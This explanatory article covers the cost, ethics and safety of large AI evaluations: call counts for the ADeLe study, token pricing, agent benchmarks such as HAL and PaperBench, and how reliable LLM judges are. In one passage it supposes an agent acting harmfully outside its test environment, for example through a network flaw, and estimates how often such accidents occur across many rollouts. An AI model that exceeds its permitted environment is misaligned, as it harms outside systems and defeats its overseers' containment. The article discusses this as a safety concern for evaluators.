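# Cost, ethics and safety in large-scale evaluations of AI models

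## What does a large model evaluation consist of?

An evaluation of an AI model tests what the model can do or how it tends to behave. Most evaluations of large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, resemble a school exam. The evaluator uses a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. The evaluator gives each item to the model being tested, called the subject model, and reports the share it got right. A run is one pass of one subject model, in one configuration, through the whole benchmark.

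AI model evaluations have become large. Report AI 800-3 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) illustrates a statistical method with data from 22 models on three benchmarks, which makes at least 66 runs. Work on that scale needs money and electricity. Some benchmarks also contain questions about weapons or abuse, which the evaluator has to store and send to other companies' computers. Other tests require a model to act, for example by breaking into a practice network, and someone has to make sure it doesn't break into anything else.

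Marking is the first step that becomes difficult at scale. A program can check a multiple-choice letter, but a correct free-text answer can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising two wordings as the same answer are themselves language models. Evaluators therefore use language models for this work. An LLM annotator is a large language model that labels items or responses in place of a human. A judge is an LLM annotator that scores a subject model's response. Each request to any of these models is a call, and a call's length is measured in tokens, the units of text (often parts of words) that models process and providers charge for.

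### One item's path to a score

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes a study large enough to illustrate all of this. The researchers wanted to know why a model fails on one item and succeeds on the next. A model's average score, such as 79.8% on a mathematics contest, doesn't show which problems it will miss, so they labelled every item with the demands it makes on whoever attempts it. The resulting collection is called ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels. The study was published in *Nature* in 2026, according to the AlphaGalileo press release *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. The counts below come from the 2025 preprint and may differ in the journal version.

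The researchers started with existing benchmarks. They searched the 2024 proceedings of six conferences for papers with "bench" in the title and added some sets from other sources. They kept only benchmarks where strong models of the time scored below 75% and a language model could check the answers. Multiple-choice questions had to offer at least four options. This left 20 benchmarks containing 63 tasks. The researchers drew up to 500 items at random from each task, for a total of 21,996.

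One of these items is a medical question about a 58-year-old man. Before the researchers tested any subject model on it, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated from 1 to 5 how accurate the recorded answer was, how much qualified people would agree on the answer, and how clear the wording was. The researchers removed every item that got a 1 on any of these ratings, about 16% of the collection, which left 18,462.

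GPT-4o then labelled each item's demands using 18 rubrics, or written scoring guides, each for a single demand such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences, or volume of work. A rubric describes six levels, from 0 (the item makes no such demand) to 5 (very high), and gives three example items for each. The researchers meant each step up to mark items that roughly a tenth as many people could solve than at the level below. Each call contained one rubric and one item, and GPT-4o reasoned step by step before giving a score. The medical question got a 5 for knowledge of applied sciences, which include medicine, a 4 for natural sciences, a 3 for logical reasoning, and a 0 for spatial reasoning and for understanding other minds. GPT-4o returned no usable label for 171 items, in some cases because a moderation filter had flagged the text. The researchers dropped those too, which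 left 18,291 items.

Then came the exam itself. Fifteen subject models took it: six from OpenAI, five from Meta and four from the Chinese company DeepSeek, from old and weak models to OpenAI's o1. Two judges, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, graded the responses. A judge received the item, the response and the reference answer, and returned a single digit from 1 (surely incorrect) to 5 (surely correct). Scores of 1 and 2 counted as failure, 4 and 5 as success. (When the researchers checked 100 gradings by hand, they found 98% correct.)

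The judges also served as a last filter on the items. If they could not agree whether GPT-4o's own answer to an item was right, the researchers considered the item hard to verify and removed it for every model. This removed about another 12% and left 16,108 items. By then, the researchers had dropped more than a quarter of the original collection, after paying to label all of it.

The usual score would be the percentage of successes. Zhou and colleagues went a step further and estimated a separate ability for each of the 18 demands. For a given demand they took the items on which no other demand had a higher level, worked out the model's success rate at each level, and fitted a falling S-shaped curve:

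p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(x − a)))

Here p is the chance of success at demand level x, s sets how steeply the curve falls, and a is the model's ability, the level at which it succeeds half the time. The medical question reaches its highest level, 5, only in applied sciences, so it is used to fit that curve but not the other 17. For Meta's largest model, Llama-3.1-405B, the natural-sciences curve is fitted to about 3,800 items and gives an ability of 4.3.

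### Counting the calls

Zhou and colleagues do not give a total number of calls, so the figures in this table are calculated from the counts in their description of the method.

| Step | Calculation | Calls | Longest output per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality labels | 3 × 21,996 items | 65,988 | no limit given |
| Demand labels | 18 × 18,462 items | 332,316 | 1,000 tokens |
| Answers | 15 × 16,108 items | 241,620 | 2,000 or 16,384 tokens |
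| Gradings | 2 × 241,620 answers | 483,240 | one digit |
| Total | | 1,123,164 | |

The study took about 1.1 million calls, and nearly four fifths of them went to annotators and judges. GPT-4o alone received close to three fifths of all calls as annotator, judge and subject model, and it graded its own answers.

The total is a minimum. GPT-4o must also have answered the 2,183 items that the last filter removed, because that filter used its answers. If the other 14 models answered them too, the total rises to about 1.22 million. Failed calls, repeats and trial runs would add to it.

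Most of the labelling happens once. To add a sixteenth subject model, a researcher would need 16,108 more answers and 32,216 more gradings, about 48,000 calls in total, but no new labels. Adding a nineteenth rubric would take 16,108 more labels and no new answers or gradings. Reusing ADeLe therefore takes fewer calls than the first total suggests, though the saving depends on other people reusing it.

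The number of calls is a poor guide to cost. Gradings make up 43% of the calls in the table, but each one produces a single digit, while an answer can run to thousands of tokens. Six of the fifteen subject models were reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and the researchers allowed these up to 16,384 tokens per item. The other nine were allowed 2,000. If every answer had reached its limit, the fifteen models would have written almost 1.9 billion tokens, compared with about half a million for all the gradings. Real answers were surely much shorter on average, but at any plausible average length they would still total far more tokens than the gradings.

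The cost of an evaluation depends on the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. A judge that returns one digit must still process the item, the reference answer and the whole response, so longer responses from the subject model make judging more expensive too. GPT-4o had to process a rubric with 18 worked examples each time it assigned one demand level. Prices per token also differ between models, so two steps with the same number of tokens can cost very different amounts.

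### Agents, and the official guidance

ADeLe's subject models gave one written reply to each item. An agent, by contrast, is a model that acts over many steps through tools such as a browser or a command line. To do this it needs a scaffold, which is software that passes the model's commands to the tools, feeds the results back and keeps track of what has happened so far. A rollout is one attempt by an agent at one task, from first step to last. An agent that has to repair a fault in a program might read some files, change a line, run the tests, see them fail and try again, and each of those steps takes at least one more call. The number of calls depends on how long the agent keeps going, so evaluators can't calculate it in advance by multiplying items by models, as they can for ADeLe.

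Two recent official documents advise evaluators on how to run such tests, but they differ in how far they cover agents. In January 2026, NIST opened a draft, AI 800-2, for public comment until the end of March. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes voluntary practices for testing both language models and agents with automatically scored benchmarks. The draft explains to technical staff how to choose objectives and benchmarks, run the evaluation, and analyze and report the results.

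The other document is *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which consists of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The Network wrote it for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks and meant it to complement NIST's draft, which goes into more detail on several points, including how to elicit a model's capabilities. The guide does not cover building new benchmarks, interpreting results, trying to break a model's safeguards, or evaluating agents, and refers readers to NIST's draft and other work for these topics.

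NIST does not seem to have revised its draft, since the Network still cited it as an initial public draft in July. In August, NIST released *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) for comment, a separate publication numbered AI 200-2. The Network's guide came after a list of agreed practices and open questions, which NIST announced in February in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

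The Network makes cost control one of its three design principles, along with comparability and realism, and tells evaluators to start with small trial runs. It also admits that nobody has settled whether running a cheaper version of an evaluation, one that uses less computing, is good practice. Its guidance is much less helpful for evaluators working with dangerous questions or a dangerous agent, because it leaves out the tests most likely to involve either.

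### Why size matters

Testing one model on 50 questions costs so little that few people would ask how much, but small choices start to matter when an evaluation makes a million calls. Using a second judge added about 242,000 calls to ADeLe. Each call used electricity and computing time that someone paid for, whether or not the second judge changed any result.

The number of copies of each item multiplies in the same way. Each item kept to the end of ADeLe was sent to models in at least 66 calls: 3 for quality, 18 for demands, 15 for answers and 30 for gradings. The researchers ran the four DeepSeek models on their own machines, so 62 of the 66 calls went to outside services. Each copy is one more that could leak, which hardly matters for a question about medieval history but matters a good deal for a harmful item, one whose text or correct answer could distress a reader or help someone do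 harm. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep full logs of the inputs and outputs of both the subject model and the judge so that others can check the result, and this sound scientific practice creates more copies.

The more rollouts an evaluation of an agent includes, the more likely a rare accident becomes. Suppose that an agent does something harmful outside its test environment (the computers, network and accounts it is meant to stay within) in one rollout out of 10,000. This rate is invented, and real rates will vary with the agent and the task. With n independent rollouts, the chance of at least one such accident is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n. That is about 1% for 100 rollouts and about 80% for 16,108, one for each item in a collection as large as ADeLe. If the rollouts share a flaw, such as a network setting that gives agents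 access outside the test environment, they are not independent, and the same accident may happen many times before anyone notices the first.

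## What does an evaluation run cost, and why?

A count of calls becomes a bill once each call has a length and a price. For one subject model, a run costs

cost = N × R × (t_in × p_in + t_out × p_out) + C

N is the number of items, and R is the number of times the model attempts each one. In an average attempt, the model reads t_in tokens and writes t_out tokens. The provider charges p_in for each token read and p_out for each token written. C is the cost of computing time for everything except the model, such as the machine that runs an agent's commands. An evaluator who tests several models adds up the costs for each. Judges' fees are extra.

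The evaluator chooses N and R. Models often answer the same question differently on a second attempt, so a careful evaluator sets R above 1, and the cost rises in proportion to R.

Providers set the prices, usually per million tokens, and charge several times as much for output as for input. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens when Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, reviewed it in September. A year earlier, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 for input and $0.40 for output.

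ADeLe has 16,108 items. If the average item in a collection that size had 300 tokens and the average answer had 1,000 (both lengths are invented), one pass would cost about $7 at the Gemini prices and about $850 at the Astra prices. If the answers ran to 16,384 tokens, the limit that Zhou and colleagues set for reasoning models, the same pass on Astra would cost about $13,200.

With agents, the input can cost more than the output. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so a simple scaffold resends the whole history of the attempt at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second, and so on, for a total of 1,000 × n(n + 1)/2 tokens over n steps. That is 55,000 tokens for 10 steps and 5.05 million for 100, so an attempt with ten times as many steps uses about 92 times as much input.

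Providers reduce this cost by caching, which means storing text that the model has already processed. OpenAI charges 25% extra to store text for Astra and takes 90% off whenever the model rereads it. The input for the 100-step rollout would cost about $50 without caching and about $6 with it. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* therefore treats cached tokens as a third category with its own price.

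### From HELM to reasoning models

Stanford University researchers released HELM, the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, in 2022. It covered 30 models and 42 scenarios, or types of test. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that provider fees ranged from $85 for OpenAI's code-cushman-001 to $10,926 for AI21's J1-Jumbo. The researchers ran the openly available models themselves, which took 540 to 4,200 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time per model. Fees and computing together cost roughly $100,000.

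The models tested in HELM answered without intermediate reasoning steps. Reasoning models, which arrived in late 2024, generate these steps before answering, and evaluators have to pay for them too. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports costs that Artificial Analysis disclosed in 2025 for seven popular benchmarks. Testing OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cost $2,767, compared with $109 for GPT-4o, which does not reason in this way.

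In the formula, this 25-fold gap comes from multiplying differences in token count and price per token. o1 produced more than 44 million tokens, about eight times as many as GPT-4o's 5.5 million. Dividing each bill by its tokens gives about $63 per million for o1 and $20 for GPT-4o, so o1's tokens were also roughly three times as expensive. These averages spread the input fees over the output tokens, so they differ from the list prices.

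Higher token use and a higher price per token also compounded in an Artificial Analysis comparison of two small Google models. Gemini Flash 2.5 used 17 times as many tokens as Flash 2.0 and cost $3.50 per million output tokens instead of $0.40, according to The Decoder's *Gemini Flash 2.5 becomes 150 times more expensive for reasoning tasks*.

Reasoning models cost much more to evaluate on average. Artificial Analysis spent about $5,200 on 12 reasoning models, or $433 each, and about $2,400 on more than 80 other models, or less than $30 each. But OpenAI's smaller reasoning model, o1-mini, cost $141, not much more than GPT-4o.

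A model that uses fewer tokens can still cost more to test if its price per token is higher. In late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 used 48 million tokens on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score over several benchmarks, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 used 81 million. Testing Opus cost $1,498, compared with $859 for GPT-5.1, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, another DeepLearning.AI article.

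Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Sonnet 5* lists amounts for September 2026 that appear to be the total cost of running the index. Both models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason.

| Model and effort | Index score | Output tokens | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 46 | 10 million | $1,537 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 50 | 19 million | $2,434 |
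| GPT-6 Astra, high | 51 | 26 million | $2,925 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 52 | 38 million | $3,803 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 53 | 60 million | $5,324 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low | 24 | 25 million | $653 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, maximum | 38 | 367 million | $6,998 |

A model with a lower list price can cost more to evaluate. Anthropic's Sonnet 5's list price per token is a fifth of Astra's, but at maximum effort Sonnet 5 wrote six times as many tokens, so its run cost more. It also scored 15 points lower.

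Astra's last few points were expensive. Going from low to medium effort added four points for about $900, while the final step to maximum effort added one point for about $1,500.

These totals don't show how much testing costs have risen since o1, because part of the increase comes from a change in the test. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the index to give more weight to agent tasks, which take more tokens. The published amounts may also be lower than the actual spending, since Artificial Analysis left repeated attempts out of its cost figures for an earlier version of the index.

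The company now prefers to compare models by average cost per task, weighted by each benchmark's share of the index. Astra at maximum effort and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53, but Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable cost $7.63. Fable wrote 78,000 output tokens per task, compared with 27,000 for Astra.

### What agents cost

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed public account of what agent evaluations cost. The leaderboard, HAL, tests agents on nine existing benchmarks in web browsing, programming, scientific research and customer service. Before HAL, setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week, and running its tasks one after another could take weeks. HAL's software spreads the tasks over hundreds of rented machines, which reduces the running time to hours, and records every token and its price.

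One evaluation of nine models on nine benchmarks took 21,730 rollouts and cost about $40,000. The average rollout cost $1.84 and used about 115,000 tokens.

That average is a poor guide for budgeting because costs varied widely between benchmarks. Averaged across the models, a run cost $13 on ScienceAgentBench, the cheapest benchmark, and more than $450 on Online Mind2Web, the most expensive. The researchers did not run Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they estimated it would cost about $20,000, half as much as everything else combined.

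The spread within one benchmark is even wider. The next table uses the ranges that Hugging Face took from the live leaderboard in April 2026, when it had grown to 26,597 rollouts. The last column divides the highest cost by the number of tasks.

| Benchmark | One run | Cheapest run | Most expensive run | Most expensive, per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciCode | 338 scientific programming problems | $0.12 | $625 | $1.85 |
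| ScienceAgentBench | 102 data-analysis tasks | $0.19 | $77 | $0.75 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing the results of 45 papers | $2 | $510 | $11.33 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Repairing 50 software faults | $4 | $1,600 | $32.00 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 tasks on websites | $5 | $1,610 | $5.37 |

The most expensive run cost $2,829 before any discount for caching. It was a run of GAIA, a set of questions that require web research. A very low cost does not necessarily mean that an agent is efficient, because an agent that crashes or gives up early also uses few tokens.

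Much of this spread comes from token prices. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, which is 150 times Gemini 2.0 Flash's input price and almost 190 times its output price. The rest depends on how many steps the agent takes, which varies with both the scaffold and the model.

On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 in a scaffold called SeeAct cost $171 and completed 42% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 in another scaffold, Browser-Use, cost $1,577, about nine times as much, and completed 40%. The two agents differ in both model and scaffold, so this pair can't show which one caused the difference. Kapoor and colleagues found that the two interact. On this benchmark, Claude models did better with Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct.

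Exgentic, a larger experiment, spent $22,000 running different agent configurations on identical tasks. The most expensive configuration cost 33 times as much as the cheapest. Hugging Face concludes from this that the choice of scaffold is one of the main causes of cost.

On HAL, higher spending often brought no gain in accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues identified the agents that gave the best accuracy for their cost, meaning that no other agent or mixture of agents did better for the same money. The most expensive run was in this group on only one of the nine benchmarks, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, the cheapest model, was in it on seven. On those seven, Gemini was the best model available for very little money, but not necessarily the most accurate.

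More reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy either. The researchers compared higher and lower reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and in 21 of them the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy. Their abstract describes higher effort as "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the count can't support that claim because it includes ties.

The finding is also narrow, covering only four models from 2025. For the three from Anthropic, "high" effort meant a budget of only 4,096 reasoning tokens. HAL ran each combination once, so some of the small differences may be chance. GPT-6 Astra's index scores rose at every step up in effort, though only by about a point at the higher settings. HAL's result is a reason to check whether extra reasoning helps on a given benchmark before paying for it, but it doesn't show that reasoning is useless.

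Evaluators also pay for runs that go wrong. After finishing an expensive set of runs on a customer-service benchmark, the researchers discovered that the scaffold's built-in examples included items from the test, and they threw the results out. On three of the benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of the failed tasks, and the provider charges for the tokens used in those tasks like any others.

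### When the test includes training a model

In the examples so far, token fees make up most of the bill. But some benchmarks require training a model before they can produce a score, which makes GPU time (the C in the formula) the main expense. The amounts that follow come from Hugging Face, which assumed $2.50 an hour for an H100, a powerful Nvidia GPU, and $1.50 an hour for the older A10.

The Well is a collection of 16 data sets of physics simulations, on subjects such as fluid flow and supernova explosions. Researchers use it to compare designs for neural networks that predict how a physical system will develop. To test a new design, the evaluator trains it five times on each data set, for 12 hours each time on one H100 GPU. Each of the five runs uses a different learning rate, a setting that controls how far each training step changes the network. That makes 16 × 5 = 80 training runs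 and 960 GPU-hours, which cost about $2,400. Comparing four designs takes 3,840 GPU-hours and costs about $9,600.

Hugging Face compares the 80 training runs with the single run that produces a usable network, and concludes that evaluation in this case takes roughly a hundred times as much computing as training. That ratio depends on what counts as training, because a developer who wanted a good network for all 16 data sets would have to do most of the same work.

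OpenAI's MLE-Bench tests how well AI agents train other models. The agent enters 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model, and has 24 hours and one A10 GPU for each. One pass through all 75 takes 1,800 GPU-hours, or $2,700. With OpenAI's o1-preview, the agent also used 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens, which brought the total to about $5,500, split about equally between GPU time and tokens. At that rate, testing six models three times each would cost close to $100,000.

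RE-Bench comes from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own. It has seven research-engineering tasks, each with a limit of eight hours on one to six H100 GPUs. One pass takes between 56 and 336 GPU-hours, or $140 to $840, before token fees. That figure also excludes the time of the human experts who made 71 attempts at the tasks for comparison.

Evaluators can do little to reduce the cost of such tests. A cheaper or terser language model reduces the token fees but not the hours of training. OpenAI made a cheaper version of PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents replicate research papers, by skipping the step that runs the agent's code, but that version tests less.

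### Testing a model while it is being built

These amounts are for testing a finished model. Developers also test models during training to see whether it is going well. They save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and can run the same benchmark on each one.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published checkpoints for this purpose in its Pythia project, with 154 for each of 16 language models, or 2,464 in total. A benchmark that takes one GPU-hour per checkpoint would take 2,464 GPU-hours for the whole set. Perlitz and colleagues observed that testing checkpoints in this way can cost more than the original training, which is most likely for small models because they are cheap to train. For a leading model that cost $50 million or more to train, a $5,000 run on each of 154 checkpoints would come to $770,000, or at most about 1.5% of the training cost.

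### Cheaper abilities, more expensive models

Token prices have fallen for years. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes evaluations cheaper over time, using three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), a set of competition mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified (repairing faults in real software). They multiplied the number of tokens each model had used, according to data from the research organisation Epoch AI, by token prices from April 2024 to November 2025, taken from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website.

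They then fitted this equation for each benchmark:

log(cost of the run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit of a score Y is ln(Y / (1 − Y)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a further point is harder to gain. β₂ is the relevant coefficient because it measures how the cost changes over time at a fixed score.

Among the models that offered the best value at their release, the cost of reaching a given score fell about 5-fold a year on the science questions and 12-fold a year on the mathematics. The estimate for software repair is also about 5-fold a year, but it is based on 13 data points, and its 90% confidence interval runs from a slight rise in cost to a 32-fold fall.

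Other estimates of the annual fall are larger. Ben Cottier of Epoch AI put it at between 9-fold and 900-fold in his talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (2025). Gundlach and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the fact that they track the price of a whole run, while Cottier tracks the price of a token. Newer models use more tokens per run, so the price of a run falls more slowly. The price of a run is the relevant figure for anyone paying for an evaluation.

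In the same data, however, the cost of running whichever model held the record on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Gundlach and colleagues give an example of how both trends can occur together. If inference (running a trained model) becomes 10 times cheaper, but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much of it, the record score costs 10 times as much as before.

On the science questions, the scores of the best-value models improved only about half as fast once the researchers held the cost of the run constant, so about half of the progress came from higher spending.

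The estimate for record-holding models is rough because only seven models held a record on the science questions and five on each of the other two benchmarks. The range is also too wide to plan with, since a $1,000 run would cost $9,000 after two years at the low end and $324,000 at the high end. Still, the upward direction fits a later finding by Artificial Analysis that GPT-6 Astra cost about 60% more per task than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at maximum effort. The cost rose because OpenAI had raised the token price 2.5-fold, and Astra's lower token use offset only part of that increase.

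The cost trend depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Checking whether a small, cheap model has reached last year's standard should get cheaper over time, but finding out what the newest models can do means paying the frontier price each time. Cottier estimated that testing the newest models thoroughly and promptly would take perhaps millions of dollars a year. He argued that this testing matters because an ability that is expensive today soon becomes cheap enough for many people to use. On that view, evaluators who cut spending now will learn about an ability only after it is widespread.

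### Why a score needs a stated budget

If a model does better when more is spent on running it, its score partly reflects the evaluator's budget. AlphaCode, a programming system from the AI company DeepMind, is an early example. It solved almost none of its test problems with one attempt at each, more than 15% with 1,000 attempts, and more than 30% with a million. Reporting only that AlphaCode scores 15% would mislead readers about what it can do, because that score holds only for a certain number of attempts.

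A note that METR published in July 2026 describes an agent by a function s(x), the score it reaches after using an amount x of money, tokens or time. Most evaluations report a single point on this curve. That is enough if the curve rises quickly and then goes flat, since any reasonable budget gives about the same score. If the curve is still rising at the chosen budget, the single point can be misleading.

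Suppose that agent A solves 60% of a benchmark at $1 per task and 62% at $100, while agent B solves 40% at $1 and 80% at $100. An evaluator who spends $1 per task will rank A higher, and one who spends $100 will rank B higher. Both results are correct, but readers who see only one of them, without the budget, can't tell that a different budget would reverse the ranking.

METR's note compares several ways to report more than one point on the curve of score against spending. An evaluator can keep raising the budget until the score stops improving, but some scores are still rising at the largest budget the evaluator can afford. The evaluator can instead fix a score and report what it costs to reach it, as Gundlach and colleagues did, though this gives no number for an agent that never reaches that score. A third option is to report the slope, which is how much the score rises each time spending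 doubles.

For tasks that an agent either solves or fails, Erol and colleagues proposed measuring the cost of a pass, which is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. An agent that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time costs $4 per solved task on average, while one that costs $3 per attempt and succeeds nine times out of ten costs $3.33. The measure assumes that someone can recognise a correct answer and keep trying until one appears, which is easy for a program with automatic tests and hard for a medical question.

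Evaluation budgets vary widely. According to Gundlach and colleagues, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. ResearchGym, a benchmark in which agents carry out machine-learning research, allows $10 in token fees per task, plus 12 to 24 hours on one small GPU. The UK's AI Security Institute capped some of its tests at 2.5 million tokens because, without the cap, the models succeeded so often that the tests no longer distinguished between them.

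The budget can change what an agent does as well as how long it works, just as people plan a job differently when they have a week rather than a day. METR's note recommends telling both agents and human participants in advance what their budget is and how their work will count. It adds that the size of this effect is not yet known.

A budget in dollars also goes out of date. OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% after releasing it, so a limit of $100 per task now buys five times as many o3 tokens as it did at launch. On HAL, Claude Opus 4.1 was among the best-value models on one of eight benchmarks when Kapoor and colleagues counted dollars, and on three when they counted tokens. If evaluators report the number of tokens as well as the amount paid, later readers can recalculate the cost at current prices.

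## What do LLM annotators and judges add to the cost?

The formula for the cost of a run covers only the subject model's answers. LLM annotators and judges add two more costs, which grow in different ways.

Labelling takes place before any subject model sees the test. With N items, L rubrics and an average price of a per call,

labelling cost = N × L × a

Grading takes place after every answer. With M subject models, R attempts at each item, J judges, Q separately graded criteria per answer and an average price of g per call,

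grading cost = M × N × R × J × Q × g

As with ADeLe, a new subject model adds to the second bill but not to the first.

ADeLe needed 332,316 calls to label its items' demands. Suppose that each call includes a 1,500-token rubric, a 300-token item and 400 tokens of reasoning by the annotator (all invented lengths). The labels would then cost about $110 at Gemini 2.0 Flash prices and about $12,600 at GPT-6 Astra prices. If two judges grade nine subject models, they produce 18 gradings per item, which equals the number of demand labels per item. If each model answered every item eight times, there would be eight times as many gradings, but the cost of the labels would stay the same.

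Zhou and colleagues estimate that grading a new model's answers and fitting its ability curves takes a few CPU-hours or less. That figure seems to include only time on the evaluator's own computer. The evaluator also pays for calls to the LLM judges, which run on the providers' machines.

### When grading costs more than the test

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's paper-replication benchmark. An agent reads one of 20 machine-learning papers, writes the code from scratch and submits it with a script that should reproduce the results. The evaluators run the script on a fresh machine, and a judge grades the outcome.

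Each paper has its own rubric, which took several weeks to write with one of the paper's authors. The rubric splits the replication into smaller and smaller requirements, down to criteria that a judge can mark as pass or fail. Some criteria concern whether the code looks correct, others whether it ran, and others whether the results match the paper's. The score is a weighted average of the marks. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 criteria, or about 416 per paper.

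The judge grades each criterion as pass or fail in a separate call, and each call includes the paper and the relevant files. Grading one submission takes about 50 million input tokens (roughly 120,000 per criterion) and 2 million output tokens.

A 12-hour attempt by an agent running on o1 costs about $400 per paper, or $8,000 for all 20. Grading with OpenAI's smaller reasoning model o3-mini costs $66 per paper and adds $1,320, or 14% of the total. With o1 as the judge, grading costs about $830 per paper, roughly twice as much as the attempt itself, and adds $16,600, or 67% of the total.

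Starace and colleagues graded partial replications of five papers by hand and compared the judges' marks with their own to find out which judge was good enough. The F1 score in the table combines the share of the judge's passes that were right with the share of deserved passes that the judge awarded. Random marking scores 0.49.

| Judge | F1 | Grading, per paper | Grading, 20 papers | Share of total |
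|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | $8 | $160 | 2% |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 | $1,320 | 14% |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 | $1,440 | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 | $2,400 | 23% |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 | $16,600 | 67% |
| Human expert | taken as correct | $1,200 | $24,000 | 75% |

The human price assumes 12 hours of work at $100 an hour. Among the models, a higher price does not reliably mean better quality. GPT-4o costs almost twice as much as o3-mini and makes more mistakes. The o1 model costs over twelve times as much as o3-mini for a gain of 0.01, and five papers are too few to confirm that gain.

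Grading also takes a larger share of the total cost when the model being tested is cheaper. If an attempt cost $40 instead of $400, grading with o3-mini would make up 62% of the total. Repeating an evaluation adds to the cost of both the attempts and the grading. Hugging Face estimates that a full PaperBench evaluation costs about $9,500 and that eight repeats cost more than $75,000.

PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version that skips running the code, grades only whether the code looks correct. The evaluator needs no GPU, and the cost of grading falls to about $10 per paper. Starace and colleagues expect the attempts to take half as long, which would bring the total cost to about $4,200.

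Code-Dev saves money by leaving out the criteria that agents find hardest. On the full benchmark, an agent running on o1 scored 43% on the code criteria, 4.5% on the criteria for running the code and 0% on matching the results. Code-Dev would report only the 43%. Scores on the two versions correlate at 0.48, so a Code-Dev score accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the full score. Code-Dev also keeps the criteria that the judge marks least reliably. As the judge, o3-mini had an F1 score of 0.72 on code, compared with 0.82 on execution and 0.94 on results.

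### How far can an evaluator trust the labels and grades?

Zhou and colleagues checked GPT-4o's demand labels against human ones. They drew 50 items for each of the 18 rubrics, 900 in total, with at least three at every level. Three people rated each item independently, then met to settle ratings that were two or more levels apart. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting consensus averaged 0.86 and ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 across the rubrics. The humans' agreement with one another before they met averaged 0.83.

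These figures are values of an index called r_WG:

r_WG = 1 − s² / σ²

Here s² is the variance of the ratings an item received, and σ² is the variance that random ratings would have, about 2.9 on a scale with six levels. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers usually call anything above 0.7 good. But two raters who differ by one level on every item, a tenfold difference on ADeLe's scale, have an s² of 0.5 and still reach 0.83. An average of 0.86 is therefore consistent with an annotator that is usually within one level of the consensus, but it doesn't show that the annotator usually picks the same level.

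The sample is large enough to rule out an annotator that labels at random, but too small to measure errors at a single level of one rubric, which may have only three items. The five raters were among the paper's authors, so the result may not hold for people who know the rubrics less well.

The researchers checked a random sample of 100 grades and found 98% correct. The 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 93% to 99.8%. Across 241,620 answers, that means roughly 600 to 17,000 wrong grades.

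A random sample of 100 answers also includes only about seven from each of the 15 subject models. If the judges misgraded one in ten of a model's answers, a sample of seven would include no misgraded answers almost half the time. The check also came after the filter for disagreements between the judges had removed many of the hardest gradings, so the 98% applies only to what remained. That filter used the answers of only one subject model, GPT-4o.

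Human checks have limits too. One researcher reviewed 50 items whose recorded answer GPT-4o had rated as surely inaccurate. The researcher agreed with GPT-4o on 32% of them, disagreed on 6%, and could not tell on the other 62%. The review covered only items that GPT-4o had rejected, so it could not find wrong answers that GPT-4o had missed.

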